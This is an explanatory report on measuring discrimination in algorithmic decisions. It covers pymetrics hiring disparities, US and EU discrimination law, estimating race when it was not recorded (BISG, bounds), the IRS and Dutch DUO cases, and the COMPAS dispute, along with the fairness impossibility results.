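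Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above 0.5 get the label "recommend". Each position receives 2,404 applications on average, so the researchers assume that employers reject nearly everyone without that label.

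Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reproduced that result, then tested each position separately when at least 30 applicants from the group being tested had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled share recommended | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
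|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The corrected column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which reduces the number of positions with adverse impact on Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6 but leaves 82 with adverse impact on Black applicants. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications they submitted. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 115,317 and 14.7%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

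The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions, probably in part because the test has more data for positions with many applicants, which makes real gaps easier to detect. Some of the other 690 positions may have gaps but too few applicants for the test to detect them.

Even moderate pooling hid disparities. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation type, only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. They therefore recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, which the guidance for New York City's Local Law 144 does not require.

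These disparities appeared even though the games contain no names, addresses or other obvious clues to race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. In an earlier company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Such a constraint can only use data from the people in the training set, and later applicants may differ from them.

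The largest weakness in the evidence is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount the harm, because applicants with no recorded race were also assessed by the affected models and because many positions did not reach the minimum of 30 known members of a group. This reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain. Applicants who state their race may score differently from those who don't, so the 10.6% could be too high or too low.

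The link to American law is also weaker than using the American standard suggests. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city in the file is London.

The study also cannot establish that the software is worse than what it replaced, because nobody recorded what human screeners would have done with the same applicants. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper's own claims are more careful. The paper does not measure whether the people the models rejected would have done the job well, or report whether a model with a smaller disparity was available.

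### People rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a harm that no comparison between groups can detect. Many employers use the same vendor, so a person whose game results suit none of its models may be rejected by all of those employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten.

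Some people would be rejected every time by chance alone. The models reject 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent and had that rejection rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The study's baseline is more exact because it uses each position's rejection rate, and the observed share of people rejected from every position exceeds it at every number of applications.

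An obvious reason for repeated rejection is that applicants can retake the games only after 330 days, so the employers they apply to in that time judge them on the same results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, and an applicant to both received the same score twice. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the repeated rejection came from models that were similar but not identical.

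To see whether ordinary hiring works the same way, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had designed their applicants to be equally attractive, while real applicants differ in ability, and ten separate human recruiters could also all reject a weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that without a measure of applicant quality they cannot tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs.

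A simulation partly answers this question. In it, 495 models scored a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom received results. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every job. But people don't apply for 495 jobs. When the simulation limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

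American discrimination law offers these applicants little unless they fail because of race, sex or another protected trait.

### What a low ratio means in American law

In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further, but it has never been enough to prove unlawful discrimination. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991.

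*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) describes the steps of a legal challenge. The measured disparity matters only at the first step, where a rejected applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for instance with evidence that scores predict performance. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

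Kim and Eisler argue that this framework suits algorithms better than human managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that women could not jointly sue the company over decisions that thousands of managers had made at their own discretion, because there was no common practice to challenge. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a continuing case about screening software, a federal court in California described the software in 2025 as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. Kim and Eisler think the main obstacle for applicants is a lack of data rather than a lack of law. The pymetrics records support that point, but they make it less clear that screening software is a unified policy, because the company had 555 models and a rejected applicant would have no way of knowing which of them produced a disparity.

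The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement since 2025. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026 against the EEOC's guidelines went beyond the guidelines. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40 year old guidance*, the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", although the statute requires the employer to prove that they are job-related. Former EEOC leaders replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

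AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment. According to the National Law Review, the agency's rescission of the 1978 guidelines was still under White House review in October, and the agency had projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, the publication adds.

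The Transportation Department also announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The health department has issued a final rule that eliminates the disparate impact standard (analysed in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

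These changes do not repeal any statute. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises its clients that the Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts. Private claims remain available unless judges rule otherwise, according to AGG's *DOJ concludes Title VII disparate impact liability is unconstitutional*. A rejected job applicant can still sue over a ratio of 0.67 but is unlikely to get help from the EEOC. The federal credit rules no longer support such a claim against the invented lender. If its loans were mortgages, the Fair Housing Act still would, and so would many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized* points out.

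In October 2026, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a case about disparate impact liability was on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

Federal data are disappearing as well. In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers, as it had proposed in July (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The commission had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. They counted employees, not applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate selection rates, but they could help show which employers to ask for those rates.

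### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has no four-fifths rule. Its equality directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The words "would put" mean that a claimant can sometimes succeed without statistics, by explaining why a rule is bound to disadvantage one group more than others.

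Where claimants do use statistics, judges decide case by case whether the gap is large enough. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought that this did not, on its face, show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. An American auditor applying the 0.8 threshold would look at one set of figures and have no reason to check whether the gap had persisted.

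Alternatives also come up at different stages in US and EU cases. In the US, an employer that has proved business necessity wins unless the applicant can identify a better option. In the EU, once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must show that its rule is necessary, which is hard to do if a less harmful rule would achieve the same aim.

The EU's protection also varies by trait. The directives on race and sex cover access to services, including loans, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. The lender would probably have to justify a ratio of 0.67 if groups A and B were ethnic groups, but if they were age groups, it would have to only where national law goes further, as it does in several member states.

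## Working out group membership when it was not recorded

The invented lender's file shows whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. In many real files that column is missing or incomplete, so an auditor cannot divide approvals by applicants for each group. The auditor can instead calculate how much the missing entries could change the result, estimate people's groups from their names and addresses, get totals from a statistics office, or search for badly treated groups without any group data.

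### Why the column is missing

American credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, although mortgage lenders must ask. Not recording race makes it harder for loan officers to use it in their decisions, but it also prevents auditors from checking for racial disparities. Even where organisations ask, many people leave the question blank. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, a paper on auditing medical algorithms, note that these gaps are often not random.

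Disability gets even less attention. New York's hiring law requires figures only for race and sex, and Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that traces the omission of disability, age and pregnancy partly to industry lobbying. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people, but auditors can't measure that harm unless they know which applicants are disabled.

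The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a European lender can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

An exception in the EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Both a vendor that develops a scoring model and a bank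 that buys it can now rely on the exception.

The conditions are strict. The organisation must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit access to authorised people and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also keep the data from "other parties". Read literally, that last condition could stop an outside auditor from seeing the ethnicity column, leaving the auditor to rely on totals that the lender calculated. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

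The first condition also makes the methods below legally relevant, because an organisation that could answer the question with totals from a statistics office would struggle to show that it needed each applicant's ethnicity.

### How much the missing entries could change

If only some entries are missing, the auditor can calculate the extremes. Suppose *x* applicants have no recorded group. A group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the system refused them all, and highest if all *x* belong to it and the system selected them all:

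selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Here "selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to the group. If the lender had another 100 applicants who left the group question blank, group B's approval rate would be between 500/1,100 and 600/1,100, or 45% and 55%. Dividing that by group A's 75% gives an impact ratio between 0.61 and 0.73. The whole range is below 0.8, so the missing entries do not matter much here.

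The blanks matter far more for a small group. If the lender also had 40 known applicants from a group C and approved 30 of them, then with the same 100 blanks, C's approval rate could be anywhere from 21% to 93%, and its ratio to group A's rate anywhere from 0.29 to 1.24.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the New York hiring audits that reported how many people had no recorded race or sex. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the groups appear among the unknown applicants in the same proportions as among the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. They preferred the first calculation because it assumes less, and because their reading of research on demographic data suggested that the second calculation's assumption rarely holds.

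Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8. The 70% is especially easy to misread because it comes from assigning all the unknown applicants to each group in turn, and they cannot belong to every group at once. The formula also holds the other groups' selection rates fixed, although those rates would change if some of the unknown applicants belonged to those groups.

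An auditor with individual rows can do better, because the rows show what the lender decided about the 100 unknown applicants. If it approved 60 of them, the auditor can try every way of dividing the 60 approvals and 40 refusals between A and B, and find that the ratio must be between 0.63 and 0.73. But when most people's group is unknown, as in the pymetrics data, bounds like these rule out very little.

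### Estimating race from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that an American belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. It combines the US census list of surnames with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. A later version adds first names.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone belongs to a group, given their surname and area, is proportional to

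P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(area | group, surname)

The first two factors multiplied together are proportional to P(group | surname), which the surname list supplies. BISG then assumes that within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, so the last factor becomes P(area | group). The result is

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of that product over all groups)

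Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are black. One of them lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 10,000 of its black people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its figure for the area gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for black. The probability that this person is black is therefore 2.4/(0.6 + 2.4), or 80%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

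The auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group, or use the probabilities as weights. Under weighting, an applicant with an 80% probability of being black and a 20% probability of being white counts as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Wastvedt and colleagues generally prefer weights, because labeling discards the difference between a probability of 51% and one of 99%.

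BISG depends on detailed census tables, and it is no help with disability, which surnames and addresses barely predict.

### What errors do to the impact ratio

Suppose the lender's auditor has only a proxy that misclassifies a random 25% of each group. The 1,000 people it labels A are 750 from A and 250 from B, so their approval rate is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 50% = 68.75%. The approval rate of those it labels B is 56.25%. The impact ratio therefore appears to be 0.82 instead of 0.67, and the lender appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

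Random errors like these are easy to correct for if the auditor knows how common they are. Here they halve the measured gap between the groups, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, so the auditor can double it to estimate the true gap.

Errors linked to the decision are more dangerous because they can distort the gap in either direction. Suppose a second proxy, based on address, has the same 25% error rate in each group as the first. It labels 250 people from B as A because they live in prosperous areas, and the lender approved 200 of them. It labels 250 people from A as B because they live in poor areas, and the lender approved only 125 of them. The approval rates now appear to be 82.5% for A and 42.5% for B, a ratio of 0.52, which makes the disparity look worse than it is.

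Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, found this kind of exaggeration in American mortgage data when they used location to label applicants by race. The size of the error depended heavily on the probability they required before assigning a label. Weighting by probability instead tended to understate the disparity. They showed that the error in the weighted estimate depends on whether decisions still differ by actual group among people with the same proxy information, such as the same address.

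Suppose that the lender's applicants from the north of a city are 75% A and 25% B, and those from the south are 25% A and 75% B. Each district has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 68.75% of those in the north and 56.25% of those in the south. The file records each applicant's district but not their group. Two lenders with very different approval practices could have produced this same file.

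| | Lender approves 75% of A and 50% of B in both districts | Lender approves the same share of A and B within each district |
|---|---|---|
| True gap between A and B | 25 points | 6.25 points |
| Gap if everyone gets their district's commoner label | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Gap with probability weights | 6.25 points | 6.25 points |
| Gap from a straight line through the two districts | 25 points | 25 points |

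The estimate in the last row extends the trend between the districts. The approval rate falls by 12.5 points as the probability of belonging to B rises from 25% to 75%, so extending the trend from 0% to 100% gives a fall of 25 points. This estimate is correct for the first lender but four times too high for the second, while the weighted estimate is correct for the second but far too low for the first. We cannot tell from the file which lender produced it, however many applicants it contains.

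Other disparities are also possible. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) shows how to calculate the full range of disparities that fit both the decisions and the census data. For the two districts, the range runs from a 62.5-point advantage for A to a 37.5-point advantage for B. An auditor can narrow this range only with better proxies or with assumptions about how the lender decides.

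Wastvedt and colleagues offer a practical way to test such assumptions, which also works for measures such as the false negative rate. They prove that the error in a weighted rate depends on the average error in the group probabilities among particular kinds of cases. For an approval rate, these are approved and refused applicants. The auditor cannot observe the two average errors but can try a range of values for them and see how much the result changes.

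The range of errors an auditor allows for has to be wide enough to include the actual errors. For the first lender in the table, the weighted approval rate for B is 59.4%, but the true rate is 50%. An auditor who allowed for average errors of up to 5 percentage points in the probabilities would put B's rate between 54.6% and 64.1%, and would miss the true rate. The actual average errors are 7.5 points among approved applicants and 12.5 among refused ones.

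### Race and tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated race from names and addresses for about 148 million tax returns, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

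The ends of that range are the weighted estimate and the straight-line estimate in the table above. The weighted estimate is too low if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being black, those who are black face more audits on average. The straight-line estimate is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being black face more audits on average. If both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

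Checking these conditions requires knowing some people's actual race. The researchers used voter registration records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, and found that both conditions held. Voters in one state may differ from taxpayers elsewhere, but modest differences would not remove the disparity, since even the low estimate is nearly three to one.

Audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, were an important source of the gap. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have produced higher audit rates for black claimants, but focusing on wrongly claimed credits tended to raise them. Part of the disparity therefore depended on which kind of error the IRS looked for.

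### Official statistics and the Dutch student grants

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk score to help find students who claimed the grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. People wrote the rules without using machine learning. The score was higher for students who were younger, lived closer to their parents or attended vocational education. For example, a 21-year-old who lived 4 km from their parents usually scored 78 if they were in the lowest level of vocational education and 52 if they were at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, and officials then chose whom to investigate.

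DUO did not record students' ethnicity or migration background. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO hired to investigate, the first evidence of a problem came from lawyers, who told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in these cases had a migration background. That figure is alarming, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO checked. Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that the early work relied on "last names and assessments".

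Statistics Netherlands already had records of where students and their parents were born. DUO sent it the student records, and it returned only totals, such as the number of vocational students aged 19 or 20 with a non-European background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten, so DUO and its auditors never saw any individual student's origin.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients in 2014 had a non-European migration background. The score classed them as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and officials then selected them for checks 6.2 times as often. Even among students the score classed as high risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. They were also three times as likely to receive a home visit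 that found nothing wrong.

The officials' selection therefore added far more to the disparity than the score did. Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause, but it found no sign of personal prejudice. It suggests that the working instructions may have contributed, for instance by exempting student houses from visits.

In 2019, the measured disparity depended on whether the comparison included students without a risk score. Students with a non-European background appeared slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be high risk, with a ratio of 0.9. But DUO could not score students whose parents' address it did not know, and about 70% of those students had a non-European background. Among scored students, Algorithm Audit's figures imply that DUO classed 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk, against 34% of everyone else.

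The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. A state commission has since advised public bodies to stop profiling citizens with data altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

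### Searching for groups without group data

DUO's records also allowed a test of a method that needs no information about ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm called hierarchical bias-aware clustering to look for groups of similar students whom the score treated differently.

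1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the outcome varies most. When the outcome is simply "high risk" or not, this is the cluster whose high-risk share is closest to half.
3. Split it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough.
5. Repeat with clusters the algorithm has not yet tried to split.

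Because the algorithm searches for differences, it will find some even in random data. The researchers therefore built the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They used a stricter significance threshold because they tested several clusters.

For 2014, the algorithm found three clusters among the 214,599 students with a score. The researchers used the official totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

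| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data produced two clusters, with 17% and 46% of students at high risk and a similar difference in background. Holstege and colleagues conclude that the method can be a starting point for human experts.

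That is a fair description, but the test was easy because the clustering used only education, age and distance, the same three characteristics that determined the score. It was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which anyone could have read from DUO's scoring table. The algorithm could not show that these students often had a migration background. The researchers learned that from the official statistics, which would be missing in the situations the method is designed for. Several of the researchers also worked for Algorithm Audit, which publishes the tool.

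The clustering also missed the most serious disparity, because it was run on the scores and not the officials' choices. It left out the 34,050 students without a score, about 38% of whom had a non-European background, and it could not separate the effects of the three characteristics. The official totals showed that the age rule by itself favoured students with a non-European background, who were older on average, while the rules on education and distance counted against them.

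The method would be more useful for a complicated model with dozens of inputs, where nobody can read the pattern from a table. Even then, someone would have to find out who was in the worst-treated cluster.

### Privacy and people who do not fit the categories

A file that lists people's ethnicity or disabilities can leak, and a later government or a new owner may use it for another purpose. When the EU was considering its amendments to the AI Act, its data protection bodies advised that any use of such data for bias testing should remain strictly necessary and "clearly circumscribed", the National Law Review reports. They supported the aim of making the Act more practical but insisted that this not weaken the protection of personal data, according to Mondaq.

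Estimating ethnicity raises the same problem as recording it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as special category data if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A European lender that estimates an applicant's ethnicity from a surname may therefore be processing special category data, and the estimate may also be wrong. The Dutch arrangement is much easier to defend, since the statistics office already held the information and released only totals. Privacy is a strong objection to having every lender keep permanent ethnicity records, but only a weak one to measuring disparities at all.

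The other objection is that the categories misdescribe people. BISG divides Americans into six groups that do not overlap, including a single "multiracial" group for everyone who belongs to more than one. Dutch statistics count someone with four grandparents from Morocco as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands, although an official who reads the surname may not see them as Dutch. The statistics also combine people from Suriname, Turkey and China into one "non-European" group, so the average can hide a disparity that affects only one of these communities.

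A black taxpayer with a common surname in a mostly white area will usually get a low probability of being black, so a weighted estimate treats that person's experience mostly as a white taxpayer's. An audit based on BISG therefore measures the treatment of black people in segregated areas better than that of black people elsewhere. Wrong guesses make estimated totals less accurate, but if guesses were used to decide who receives compensation, a wrong one would deny money to someone with a valid claim.

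Where the law allows it, the lender could ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, after it has made its decisions and with a promise to use the answers only for the audit. With 100 answers from each group and the lender's true approval rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would typically run from about 12 to 38 percentage points. That is far narrower than the range from −37.5 to 62.5 that was consistent with the data from the two districts, and the survey uses people's own descriptions of themselves. The lender would still have to persuade most of the sample to answer, since applicants who were turned down may be less willing to do so.

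## Comparing error rates, and why the measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure how often a lender's decisions are wrong. In both groups, 92% of the invented lender's approved borrowers repay, but its error rates favour group A. It refuses a smaller share of A's creditworthy applicants (14% against 23%) and approves a larger share of A's applicants who would not repay (30% against 10%).

Of the 250 people refused in group A, 110 (44%) would have repaid, compared with 140 of the 500 (28%) refused in group B. So a refusal in group A is more likely to be a mistake, even though a creditworthy applicant from group A is less likely to be refused. A critic and a defender of this lender could both quote accurate percentages from the same eight numbers, much as critics and defenders of COMPAS did in 2016.

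### The dispute over COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS risk scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and found incorrect matches in nearly 4% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, though an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime.

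The developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica combined medium and high into one higher-risk category, so a false positive is someone with a higher-risk score who did not reoffend, and a false negative is someone with a low score who did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
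| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against black people, mainly on the basis of its two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

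Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, replied with a critique based on the same data. It argued that precision is similar for the two groups and slightly higher for black defendants, so a higher-risk score did not exaggerate their risk compared with white defendants'. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the error rates ignore differences in base rates. In this file, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

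Northpointe also objected to the combined category. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only "high" scores made the contrast starker, with false positive rates of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

ProPublica's answer on base rates was weaker. It used the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. A higher score was therefore weaker evidence that a black defendant would reoffend. ProPublica also concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but in its own table 59% of the higher-scoring white defendants reoffended, against 63% of the black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a score changes the odds of reoffending, and those odds started higher for black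 defendants.

Neither side noticed a mistake in the file. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had kept everyone it could follow for two years, plus anyone who reoffended within two years even if the follow-up was shorter. A person scored in October 2014 was therefore included only if they reoffended. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, and precision falls to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

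The false positive rates do not change, because the mistake added only people who reoffended. The false negative rates barely change, because these extra people had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding holds after the correction. Northpointe's also holds, but less well, since the gap in precision grows from about 4 percentage points to 6 and nearly half of the higher-risk labels are wrong.

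### Why the rates are tied together

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the error rates cannot all be equal.

The proof only requires counting. In a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision.

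1. *pN* applicants would repay, and the lender approves TPR × *pN* of them.
2. For each approved applicant who repays, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV who do not. At 92% precision, that is 8/92, or about 0.087.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of approved applicants who do not repay. Dividing by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of applicants who would not repay, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

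The false positive rate is 4 × 0.087 × 0.8625, or 30%, for group A and 1.5 × 0.087 × 0.767, or 10%, for group B. If the lender improved its model for group B until the true positive rate there was also 86.25%, with precision still at 92%, group B's false positive rate would be 1.5 × 0.087 × 0.8625, or 11.25%, still far below group A's. The gap remains because the first factor is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, and the lender cannot change it by adjusting its model.

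The lender can equalise any two of the three measures and leave the third unequal. The table shows one way to equalise each pair, with rounded figures.

| Equal measures | Approved in A | Approved in B | Unequal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | 690 repay, 60 do not | 518 repay, 45 do not | False positive rate: 30% and 11% |
| Both error rates | 690 repay, 60 do not | 518 repay, 120 do not | Precision: 92% and 81% |
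| Precision and false positive rate | 230 repay, 20 do not | 460 repay, 40 do not | True positive rate: 29% and 77% |

The result in the last row is absurd. The lender could produce it by keeping a random third of the 750 people it now approves in group A and rejecting the rest. That would deny loans to 460 people who would have repaid them, without benefiting group B.

The same choice arises with COMPAS. Chouldechova calculates that giving black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate to around 70%. If black defendants instead had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, precision would be 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may be the best option in some cases. One way to achieve it is to set a different cut-off for each race,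 but that means treating defendants differently by race.

### The same conflict in scores

These results concern yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind them. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
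- **Balance for the positive class.** People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

If a score is calibrated, everyone's scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. Ten people with a score of 0.7, for instance, contribute 7 to the total, and 7 of them repay. Let *y* be the average score of applicants who would repay and *x* the average of those who would not. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so for the invented lender:

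- Group A: 800*y* + 200*x* = 800, so *x* = 4(1 − *y*)
- Group B: 600*y* + 400*x* = 600, so *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*)

Both equations hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly. With a less accurate score, if applicants who would repay averaged 0.90 in both groups, those who would not repay would average 0.40 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

The other exception is when the groups have equal base rates, because the two equations are then the same. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. A lender could then always meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing between applicants.

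The theorem applies whether the scores are a model's output or a loan officer's estimates, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

### How much "nearly equal" allows

Few auditors would insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a proportional error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or the score is nearly perfect, with people who would repay averaging at least 1 − *f*(ε). The function is

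*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

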